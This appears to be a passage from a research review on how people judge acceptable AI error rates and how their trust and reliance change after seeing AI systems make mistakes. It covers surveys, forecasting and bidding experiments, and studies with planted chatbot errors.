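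Kelley and colleagues also asked people to describe whether and why they check AI output. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they checked at least some of the time. Several reasons correspond to terms in the three-option rule. One person always checked "as I am responsible for the results" (accountability), and another never did because "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step" (verification cost). Others said they used AI only for entertainment or for tasks too minor to be worth checking. The survey didn't require anyone to name an acceptable error rate. When asked what else they would like to know, some people wanted the percentage of answers that are wrong. Without that figure, they would have had difficulty comparing the tool with any limit of their own.

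### Missed emergencies and false alarms

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults across Sweden in 2025. It described three situations: sorting patients with chest pain by urgency, sorting patients with sore throats, and detecting heart attacks from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each one, respondents read how well humans currently perform, then stated the largest number of cases an AI should be allowed to get wrong.

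In the chest pain scenario, a nurse correctly refers 84 of every 100 patients with a true emergency and misses 16. Physicians would allow an AI to miss 5, and the public would allow it to miss none. (The public's figure is presumably a median, since a mean of zero would require every respondent to answer zero.) The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need a referral, and both groups wanted the AI to reduce this to 50. In the other two scenarios, both groups also demanded more of the AI than of the humans.

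Roughly 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) responded. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply, and the abstract does not show whether non-respondents would have required as much accuracy.

Doctors measure these two kinds of error with *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that a test catches, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Most systems of this kind give each patient a risk score and refer everyone above a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, they catch more emergencies but also refer more people who are well. Arvidsson remarked in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI would never miss a serious disease if it called everyone sick, but it would be useless.

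*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) cites studies of AI systems tuned to catch over 99% of abnormal chest X-rays. This tuning reduced their specificity to between 28% and 67%, so they also flagged about a third to nearly three quarters of the normal X-rays.

How far to lower the cut-off depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Suppose that catching the last five emergencies among a thousand callers means sending 200 more healthy people to hospital, or 40 for each emergency. This is worthwhile if missing an emergency is more than 40 times as bad as a needless trip. A caller who imagines being one of the five will probably say it is. A physician in a crowded emergency department, who sees how 200 extra patients lengthen everyone else's wait, may disagree. The University of Gothenburg similarly attributes the gap between the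 public and physicians to how each group weighs missed disease against unnecessary investigation. Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) were also concerned that AI systems tend to favour sensitivity and so produce more false positives.

The Swedish respondents set a separate limit for each kind of error, so they could demand zero missed emergencies without accepting more false alarms. Both groups asked for fewer errors of both kinds than the nurse makes. Changing the AI's cut-off can't achieve this unless the AI is better than the nurse at telling sick people from healthy ones. Chatbot users face a similar trade-off, because a model that withholds doubtful answers also withholds some correct ones. Users asked only how many errors they would accept have no reason to mention that loss.

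### Algorithms for credit, parole, hiring and health

Before ChatGPT existed, people already said they would accept far fewer errors from algorithms than they expected them to make. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) used a household survey of 3,086 people, representative of adults in Germany, to ask about algorithms that predict whether someone will fail to repay a debt, whether an offender will commit another crime, whether a job applicant is suitable, and whether an insured person lives healthily. For example, interviewers asked people to imagine 100 offenders who would reoffend and to say how many the computer program would wrongly clear. They then asked people the most mistakes of this kind they would accept, and repeated both questions for offenders who would not reoffend.

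Respondents estimated error rates of about 20% to 30% and accepted only 5% to 7%. 61% of respondents underestimated the error rate of COMPAS, a program US courts use to assess offenders. For credit scores from Schufa, Germany's main credit agency, 45.5% underestimated the error rate and 33% overestimated it, judged against the accuracy Schufa itself reports.

When the thing predicted is rare, even the small error rates that people accept can mean that most of an algorithm's flags are wrong. About 21 in every 1,000 people in Germany default within a year. On average, respondents required the algorithm to catch 20 of the 21 and allowed it to flag 58 of the 979 reliable payers by mistake. An algorithm that met this standard would flag 78 people, and people who accept "six errors in a hundred" may not realise that about three quarters of those flagged would be reliable payers.

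Personal interests influenced the answers. People who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to accept an algorithm that wrongly rated applicants as suitable, which could work in their favour. People with higher incomes accepted fewer errors in credit scoring. People who expected more errors also accepted more, though the correlations were modest (0.27 to 0.43). Interviewers always asked how many errors people expected before asking how many they would accept, so some people may have set their limit by lowering their estimate.

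These limits show how accurate people think an institution ought to be. They don't measure how much error people tolerate, because someone applying for a flat can't opt out of a credit score they find too inaccurate.

### Do people demand more of AI than of humans?

The Swedish results seem to support the common claim that people forgive errors in humans that they would not forgive in machines. A smaller survey supports it more directly. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital that had begun using AI to assess knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. The AI misclassified its first patient, and the team was surprised at how sceptical this made them. At a morning conference, they asked the radiology department's staff what error rate they would accept on such X-rays from human readers, and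 then from an AI. The average answers from 44 people were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. In an earlier test, the AI had made errors in 13% of cases and human readers in 10% to 14%, so both had error rates above the staff's limit for AI.

The result is fragile. The team excluded one person who would have accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would move the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI. Everyone also answered the question about humans first, which may have encouraged them to give a lower figure for AI.

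Rebitschek and colleagues avoided this problem. Except for the credit questions, which everyone answered about Schufa, they randomly assigned half of the respondents to answer about computer programs and the other half about human experts. They found no consistent difference between the two groups in how many errors people expected or accepted. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from human experts than from algorithms, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms.

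| Survey | Errors accepted from AI or an algorithm | Human figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Arvidsson and colleagues, physicians | 5 missed emergencies in 100 | 16, the nurse's current performance |
| Arvidsson and colleagues, public | 0 missed emergencies in 100 | 16, the nurse's current performance |
| Lenskjold and colleagues | 6.8% | 11.3%, the rate the same staff accepted from humans |
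| Rebitschek and colleagues | 5% to 7% | No consistent difference in the rate a separate group accepted from experts |

The human figures in the table are of different kinds. Arvidsson and colleagues compare the errors people would allow an AI with the errors a nurse actually makes. If they had asked how many emergencies a nurse should be allowed to miss, many people might have said none. The German answers make this likely, because people there also wanted human experts to make far fewer errors than they thought the experts made. Wanting AI to do better than current practice is a double standard only if people would not want the same from humans.

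People who state a strict limit may still accept an AI that exceeds it. A person who thinks an AI should miss no emergencies might still prefer one that misses 10 to a nurse who misses 16. Under the decision rule, a person who saves effort by using AI should accept slightly more errors from it than from a human. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* makes the related point in its introduction that an AI of modest accuracy can still be worth having if it eases workloads or gives more people access to care.

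Some professionals set a standard for AI that nearly all of their colleagues would fail. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that an AI must match the error rate of the best-performing dermatologist before it is used to support diagnosis. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of interview studies, found that patients, clinicians and researchers all considered high accuracy essential but disagreed about the minimum. Some insisted that AI should work "flawlessly". By contrast, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes only that an AI working alone should do no worse than the professional standard for human reports.

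Some reasons to be stricter with AI have nothing to do with prejudice. Lenskjold and colleagues mention the fear of unknown errors, and point out that approved medical algorithms are usually locked, so they do not learn from a mistake as a new colleague would. One faulty system may also repeat the same error across thousands of a hospital's patients, whereas a careless reader affects only their own patients.

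Reactions to actual mistakes are also inconclusive. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students commented on mistakes by human tutors and by AI tutors five times each, and showed no consistent difference in how they reacted. One was forgiving because "We humans make mistakes", while another comment explained an AI tutor's mistake by saying that AI doesn't remember much. Ten comments is a small sample, and a tutor's mistake does a student little harm. The evidence for a general double standard is therefore weak. People often want AI to outperform humans when a survey includes a figure for human performance, but this preference is much less clear when the survey leaves it out.

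### Accuracy weighed against other features

Choice experiments can measure how much accuracy people would give up for something else, which a survey that asks only about errors can't do. Respondents choose repeatedly between imaginary tools that differ in several features, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. Ploug and colleagues (2021) used this method to study what the Danish public wants from AI in hospitals. The three most important features were that a physician remains responsible for diagnosis and treatment, that the AI's advice is explainable, and that the system has been tested for discrimination. Accuracy was also included but ranked below these three. Such rankings depend partly on the options shown, since a feature that varies only a little between the imaginary tools will seem unimportant.

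*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025) asked surgical patients to choose between a human doctor with lower-quality information and an AI such as ChatGPT, on its own, with much better information. It reports that patients preferred the doctor, but its text and figure caption label the two options in opposite ways, which leaves some doubt about the ratings. If the preference is real, better accuracy alone would not win these patients over, so asking what error rate they would accept would not show what they need in order to choose the AI.

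Accuracy mattered more when people chose between chatbots. *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (2025) found that women cared more about the usefulness of the information and the accuracy of the responses than about the price or the collection of their data. This comes closer to measuring tolerance for a language model's errors, but it shows only how important accuracy is relative to other features, not the error rate at which a woman would stop using the chatbot.

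Surveys of professionals have begun to cover both chatbot use and acceptable error, but separately. *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology* (2026) covers British rheumatology staff's use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but its question about acceptable error concerns AI predictions of how well a treatment will work. A survey of how much error people accept from language models would have to specify a task and whether the user will check the answer, then vary the error rate. Besanson and Todeschini recommend experiments of this sort to measure how accuracy affects adoption.

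A survey asking how accurate people need a language model to be might not find a sharp limit. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people offered an average of $0.27 for the chance to use an AI tool after seeing it make one error, and $0.21 after seeing it make five.

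## Experiments in which people see an AI make mistakes

People usually rely less on a tool after they see it make mistakes. The size of the drop varies widely between experiments, and it is still unclear whether people hold a mistake against a machine more than against a person.

### Betting on a statistical model or on oneself

The best-known experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants acted as university admissions officers. They read the application details of real MBA students, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each student would rank among classmates. A statistical model built on the same data also made predictions. In another task, participants and a statistical model each ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers.

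The first study randomly assigned 361 people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then forecast the percentiles of ten more students, with $1 paid for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

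The model was the better choice for every group, because human forecasts contained 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than those who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw forecasts from both the model and a human, and 83% of them saw the model do better. They were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a human's larger errors did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human.

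The drop could be small. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state's rank exactly right. Among these participants, 63% of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

People lost confidence in the model partly because they had overestimated it. Before seeing any forecasts, people in this study expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, when it could manage only 6. Those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. It was reasonable for them to rely on the model less, but the lowered expectations do not explain why so many preferred a worse forecaster. After practicing, people also expected fewer perfect ranks from themselves, about 8 instead of 17, but their confidence in their own forecasts did not fall significantly.

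The design also left out the main reason for using a chatbot, which is to save work. Participants made all the forecasts themselves whichever option they chose. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's mistakes may still use it to save an hour of writing.

### Why people also prefer algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. Their participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

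weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

The percentages here measure how far people moved their estimates toward the advice, from 0% if they ignored it to 100% if they adopted it. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. People who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way, and those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). When 119 academic researchers tried to predict the attraction result, they expected people to favour the human advice.

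Both findings can hold because Logg and colleagues never told participants how accurate the advice was. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who had not seen the model perform either, preferred it to the human or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues reran the control condition of the airline task with 403 people, 88% chose the statistical model when the alternative was another participant's forecast, and 66% did when it was their own. So people tend to start with a favourable view of an algorithm and lower it when they see errors. Whether they end up preferring a human's forecast depends partly on whose it is, and some apparent aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own judgement.

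Experts may feel this attachment more strongly. In another of the experiments, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, lay people made more accurate forecasts than the professionals. A professional who rejects a chatbot's answer may therefore reject most advice, rather than have an unusually low tolerance for AI errors.

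*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) also found little prejudice against the algorithm label alone. It asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. The experiment tested reactions to the source, not to a record of mistakes, so its result is compatible with the 2015 findings.

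### Control and the ability to learn

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a preregistered study of 280 people, found that participants were significantly less averse to a model when they could adjust its predictions. This closely replicates an earlier finding by Dietvorst and his co-authors. Showing people how the model reached its predictions did not reliably make them use it more.

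Chatbot users can edit, ignore or regenerate any part of an answer. This gives them far more control than participants in the 2015 experiments, who had to commit to a model for ten rounds, so those experiments may overstate how readily people would abandon a chatbot.

In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found another reason for harsh reactions. Consumers tended to avoid algorithmic advice because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn reduced this aversion. A chatbot that rewrites its answer after a correction appears to learn, even if it repeats the mistake in the next conversation. People may therefore forgive it more easily than a fixed forecasting formula, though this is a guess.

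### The appeal of a near-perfect forecast

People sometimes knowingly choose a forecaster who is worse on average. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, ran nine studies with 4,820 participants and traced this choice to diminishing sensitivity to error. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, gives the example that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12.

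This can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose an algorithm misses by 9 units every time, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and misses by 20 the other half. The algorithm is more accurate, because the human's average error is 10. But if displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm causes a displeasure of 3 every time, while the human causes 0 half the time and about 4.5 the other half, or about 2.2 on average. The human therefore looks like the better choice.

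Participants behaved much like this. They paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other experiments, the researchers made the outcome harder to predict, which lowered any forecaster's chance of a perfect forecast, including the algorithm's. The algorithm still followed the best possible strategy, but people became more likely to rely on their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

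People may also compare an algorithm with a target instead of with what they would use instead of it. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal, and then stuck with human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Someone who says in a survey that an AI should miss no emergencies, and rejects it because it misses some, would be making the same comparison.

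This account suits numerical forecasts, where errors vary in size. A court case that a chatbot cites either exists or does not, so people who want the best chance of a perfect answer should choose whichever source is right more often. Diminishing sensitivity to error could matter more for estimates and drafts, which can be nearly right.

### Bidding for an AI tool

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues measured in money how much an AI tool's errors reduce its value to users. The tool draws diagrams from written prompts. Having people choose between two forecasters shows which one they prefer, but doesn't measure this loss of value.

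The 577 participants, all US adults, first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams from prompts attributed to a hypothetical person. The diagrams ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. Participants earned $0.10 each time they correctly guessed whether the tool would succeed. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, either the simplest ones or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results, including the percentage of errors, so they did not have to spot the errors themselves.

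Participants next saw eight new sketches. For each, they bid for the chance to write a prompt themselves and earn $0.50 if the tool drew the right diagram. The bidding followed the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which rewards people for bidding what the chance is worth to them. After each bid, the computer draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays that price and uses the tool. Otherwise, the participant pays nothing and doesn't use it.

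If someone thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, a try is worth $0.30 to them (60% of $0.50). Bidding $0.40 could only win them extra tries priced between $0.30 and $0.40, which lose money on average. Bidding $0.20 would make them miss tries priced between $0.20 and $0.30, which make money on average. Their best bid is therefore $0.30. If a bidder is neutral about risk and doesn't mind the effort, their bid divided by $0.50 is the chance of success they expect.

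| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Mean bid | Chance of success the bid implies | Bid if the observed success rate carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | $0.25 |

Both drops in the mean bid were statistically significant, but they totaled only $0.06. A risk-neutral bidder who expected the observed error rates to continue would have lowered their bid by $0.20. People who had seen five errors bid close to the risk-neutral amount, while those who had seen only one error bid $0.18 below it. By that standard, people who had seen one error gave the tool too little credit for its nine successes.

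The comparison is only rough, mainly because participants had to write their own prompts, and they could not tell from the tool's record with somebody else's prompts how well it would do with theirs. The new diagrams also differed from the old ones. Participants who disliked risk, or the work of writing a prompt, would bid even less.

A sensible bidder would weigh the ten demonstrations against earlier experience with AI. If that experience counts for as much as *n* demonstrations, seeing five errors instead of one should lower the bid by $0.20 × 10/(10 + *n*), which is $0.06 when *n* is about 23. Regular AI users could easily have that much experience. The small drop in bids may therefore reflect views of AI that people already held, rather than a high tolerance for errors. The averages also do not show how many people bid nothing, which would be the clearest sign that the error rate exceeded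 their tolerance.

Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to do more harm than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple tasks seems less predictable. The mean bid was $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). They had designed the study to detect a gap of about $0.05, so they could have missed a smaller effect. Participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be did differ significantly between the easy-error and hard-error groups.

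In a comparison the researchers had not planned, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. After five easy errors, they also bid $0.09 less than people who followed AI more. Perhaps people who know AI better already expect the uneven reliability that Gans models, so an error on an easy task surprises them less. These results need to be tested in a new study.

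### Mistakes in conversation

A chatbot can also argue for its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again. The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model since withdrawn, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned to it. In the first four conversations of the first experiment, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

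The 123 students in this experiment learned the correct answer after every conversation, and they relied more on the language model when it had been right more often. On the fifth question, 95% adopted its answer if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In a second experiment, participants did not learn the correct answers, and about 90% adopted the model's answer whatever its record, so people's reactions to errors depend on whether they find out about them.

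The researchers had picked a fifth question on which participants had little confidence in their own answer, which may help explain why 61% followed an adviser after four errors in a row. In the third experiment, they instead picked the question that each person had been most confidently right about. With feedback, only 21% gave in to a language model that had always been wrong, compared with 67% if it had always been right. The three-option rule predicts that people with no good answer of their own will accept more errors, because their alternative is weaker.

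The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants following the same instructions to persuade. Everyone received feedback. The table gives the share of people who adopted the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Language model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

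A mixed record lowered the language model's rate of persuasion by 35 percentage points and the human advisers' by 6, a significant difference. Similarly, errors in the forecasting experiments lowered confidence in the machine more than in the person. The language model with a mixed record still persuaded at least as many people as the humans did, because it started with a large lead. In the first conversation, before it had any record, 83% of the people it disagreed with adopted its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers.

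These results do not show that people forgive humans more readily. Participants did not know whether their adviser was human, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. The human advisers wrote messages about a quarter as long as the language model's and often knew little about the question. People may have relied on the human advisers so little from the start that errors could not reduce their trust much.

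### Severe errors and human-like tools

People also react to errors they have only imagined. In *To Err is (Not) Human*, Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022) showed people two graphs of a surgeon's errors. One had more errors, but most were minor. The other had fewer errors, but severe ones were about as common as minor ones. Most people thought the second graph better represented a robot surgeon, and they made the same choice for a driverless car. Someone who believes this can agree that AI makes fewer mistakes and still have a reason to avoid it, because people should accept a lower error rate when the possible loss is larger.

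In a later study, people imagined going to an emergency room with stomach pain. They preferred a human to an AI if they needed their appendix removed and severe errors were possible, but had no preference if they needed an X-ray and only minor errors were possible. The severity of errors may not fully explain this difference, because people may object to an AI operating on them for other reasons.

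Severity may matter less after an error has happened. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a finding by Renier and colleagues that people lose trust in algorithms more quickly after errors, regardless of the errors' severity. Both results could be true if people treat any error as evidence that the algorithm is faulty, but decide whether to use a faulty algorithm based on the possible loss.

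Indiana University's short project summary, *Tolerance for Error in Human-Like AI*, reports that people were more lenient towards human-like AI when it misheard or mistyped something, but also felt freer to express frustration or aggression towards it. The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. The leniency may also not extend to more serious errors, such as inventing a source.

In a more indirect test by Jones and colleagues, some participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a message naming one answer as correct. Among those given feedback, 25% followed this hint on the last question if earlier hints had been right, and 6% if they had been wrong. Among participants who had a conversation, the figures were 67% and 21%. Conversation made people more willing to follow both good and bad advisers, but there was no clear evidence that it protected the adviser's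 reputation from errors. The adviser could also present arguments in conversation, and these, rather than a human-like manner, may have persuaded people.

### Whether trust returns

After a run of errors, people can stay cautious for a long time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with the system's confidence as a percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so people could not draw on their own knowledge. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth.

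Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was higher when it was right. For one group, the 11th to 15th answers were all wrong but came with confidence of 70% or more. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that didn't see these misleading answers. In another group, those five answers were right but came with low confidence, and bets fell much less. Even so, after those five answers this group earned almost as little as the first, about 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0, while the control group earned 5.2.

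Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors people saw. A single error had no statistically clear effect on bets. On the last 20 questions, people who had seen five errors bet an average of 5.3 cents on their judgement, while those who had seen none bet 6.8 cents. The group that had seen five errors bet less even though they had by then relearned to tell right answers from wrong ones, judging 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% in the group that had seen none.

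The bets measure trust only indirectly, because participants could also bet that the system was wrong. A low bet shows that participants doubted their own judgment of the system, including how they read its confidence percentage. Many chatbots give no such percentage, and their users can often judge an answer partly by what they already know. Trust could therefore recover faster or slower with a chatbot.

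Ordinary usage data can exaggerate how much an error changes behaviour. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did after an AI contradicted a strongly held belief and they barely changed their estimate. On the next task, they revised their estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Once the analysis accounted for stable differences between participants and other factors, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the apparent reaction seems to have come from differences between the people and between the tasks they faced. People who seldom follow an AI are also the most likely to dismiss its advice as an obvious mistake.

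Researchers have paid less attention to the order of errors than to their number. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a language model from the first conversation, and that errors reduced this reliance more clearly than successes raised it. This suggests that people have more trust to lose when an error comes early, but the study did not compare early errors with late ones. Anthis and colleagues showed the diagrams to some people from easiest to hardest and to others in reverse, so the same errors came early for some and late for others. They used the order only as a control in their analysis and reported no estimate of its effect.

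An early error could matter more outside the laboratory than these experiments can show. Participants in the betting game had to see another 45 answers after the bad run, but a new user who gives up on a chatbot after a bad first week never sees the later answers that might have restored their trust.

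## Experiments on checking, unnoticed errors and accountability

The people who bid for the diagram tool knew how many errors it had made. Chatbot users rarely know this, because nobody marks the wrong answers for them. Someone who acts on a wrong answer may have accepted the risk, or may have felt sure the answer was right. To tell these apart, researchers plant errors in an AI's answers, let people check them, and vary the burden of checking or the penalty for a mistake.

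### Planted errors in an optional chatbot

The term "cognitive surrender" comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), where it means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which is deliberately handing part of a task to a tool such as a calculator. Press reports in 2026 warned that chatbot users were giving in to cognitive surrender.

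Their participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked on puzzles alone and 238 could open a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

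| | No chatbot | Chatbot gives the right answer | Chatbot gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Answers people followed after opening it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Puzzles people solved, whether or not they opened it | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

In the Futurism article *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*, Tangermann reported that people followed the chatbot's wrong answers 79.8% of the time. That figure covers only the puzzles on which they chose to open the chat. They opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (52.8% × 79.8%).

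Even the 42% overstates the harm, because people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first. A better measure is the drop in the share of puzzles solved, from 45.8% to 31.5%. Assuming the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open it, the whole drop came from the puzzles where they did, and on those the drop was 27 percentage points. So roughly one wrong answer in four led someone to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. By the same calculation, opening the chat when it was right raised the share solved by 46 points.

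Access to this very unreliable chatbot therefore helped on balance. People with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it. On these figures, the chatbot would have kept helping until about 64% of its answers were wrong. As the decision models predict, people who would often be wrong on their own can gain from a tool with a high error rate.

But participants do not seem to have known how high the error rate was. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without it, and the ratings did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. In a later experiment, people rated each answer separately and were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Someone who knowingly accepts a risk of error should feel less sure of the result, so these ratings suggest most of the errors went unnoticed.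 *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, in which even wrong advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know, although accuracy is rewarded.

Shaw and Nave's data can't show that everyone who followed a wrong answer "surrendered" to the chatbot. Across all three experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every case of following as surrender, including any cases where someone worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot give the same answer.

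### Rewards, feedback and deadlines

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people online, one group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in a control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

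The three-option rule suggests two explanations for why people started checking. They may have tolerated the risk of errors until the money raised the stakes, or they may have underestimated it until the feedback showed them that the chatbot was wrong more often than they thought. Since the same group received both the money and the feedback, we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

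Rewards and feedback also improved people's own reasoning. On the one puzzle each person had to solve without the chatbot, accuracy was 42.4% in the control group and 64.2% in the group with rewards and feedback. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 30.7% in the control group and 45.5% in the rewarded group, about 12 and 19 percentage points lower than without it. The rewarded group did better with a wrong chatbot largely because it was better at the puzzles. The results don't show that rewards and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, but the estimates are imprecise, partly because each person did only one puzzle alone.

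A deadline had little effect on reliance in the second experiment, where about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Those with the deadline opened the chat on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without one, and there was no clear evidence that they became less selective about which answers to follow. They did solve fewer puzzles, with or without help. A deadline makes both checking and working alone harder, so the three-option rule does not clearly predict whether reliance should rise or fall.

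### When checking is easier than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) more directly varied how much effort checking took. Earlier experiments had generally found that explaining an AI's answer did not stop people from accepting wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected this was because reading the explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task.

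Across five studies, 731 participants tried to find the true exit of a maze among four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake. During the main task, participants did not learn whether their answers were right, which kept their opinions of the AI from shifting with its results.

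In small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), measured on the statistical model's scale rather than in percentage points. The researchers had also expected a drop in medium-sized mazes but did not find a clear one. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze themselves, were no better than no explanation.

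In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made mistakes easier to notice. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that people who accepted wrong exits in the other versions hadn't noticed the mistake.

But people partly choose how hard to look for mistakes, and money affects that choice. In another study, 114 people solved some mazes for a bonus of $0.01 each and others for $0.50. They overrelied less when the bonus was larger, by 0.93 on the statistical model's scale (0.41 to 1.46). The AI was no less accurate when the bonus was larger, so people seem to have adjusted their effort to the stakes. In these experiments, people thus overrelied on AI both because they missed errors and because they looked less carefully when they had less to gain.

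Mazes are an unusually good case for explanations because the path always showed when a suggestion was wrong, and checking it required no background knowledge. A chatbot's explanation, by contrast, can be as false as its answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot justified each wrong answer, and people who opened the chat followed about four in five of those answers.

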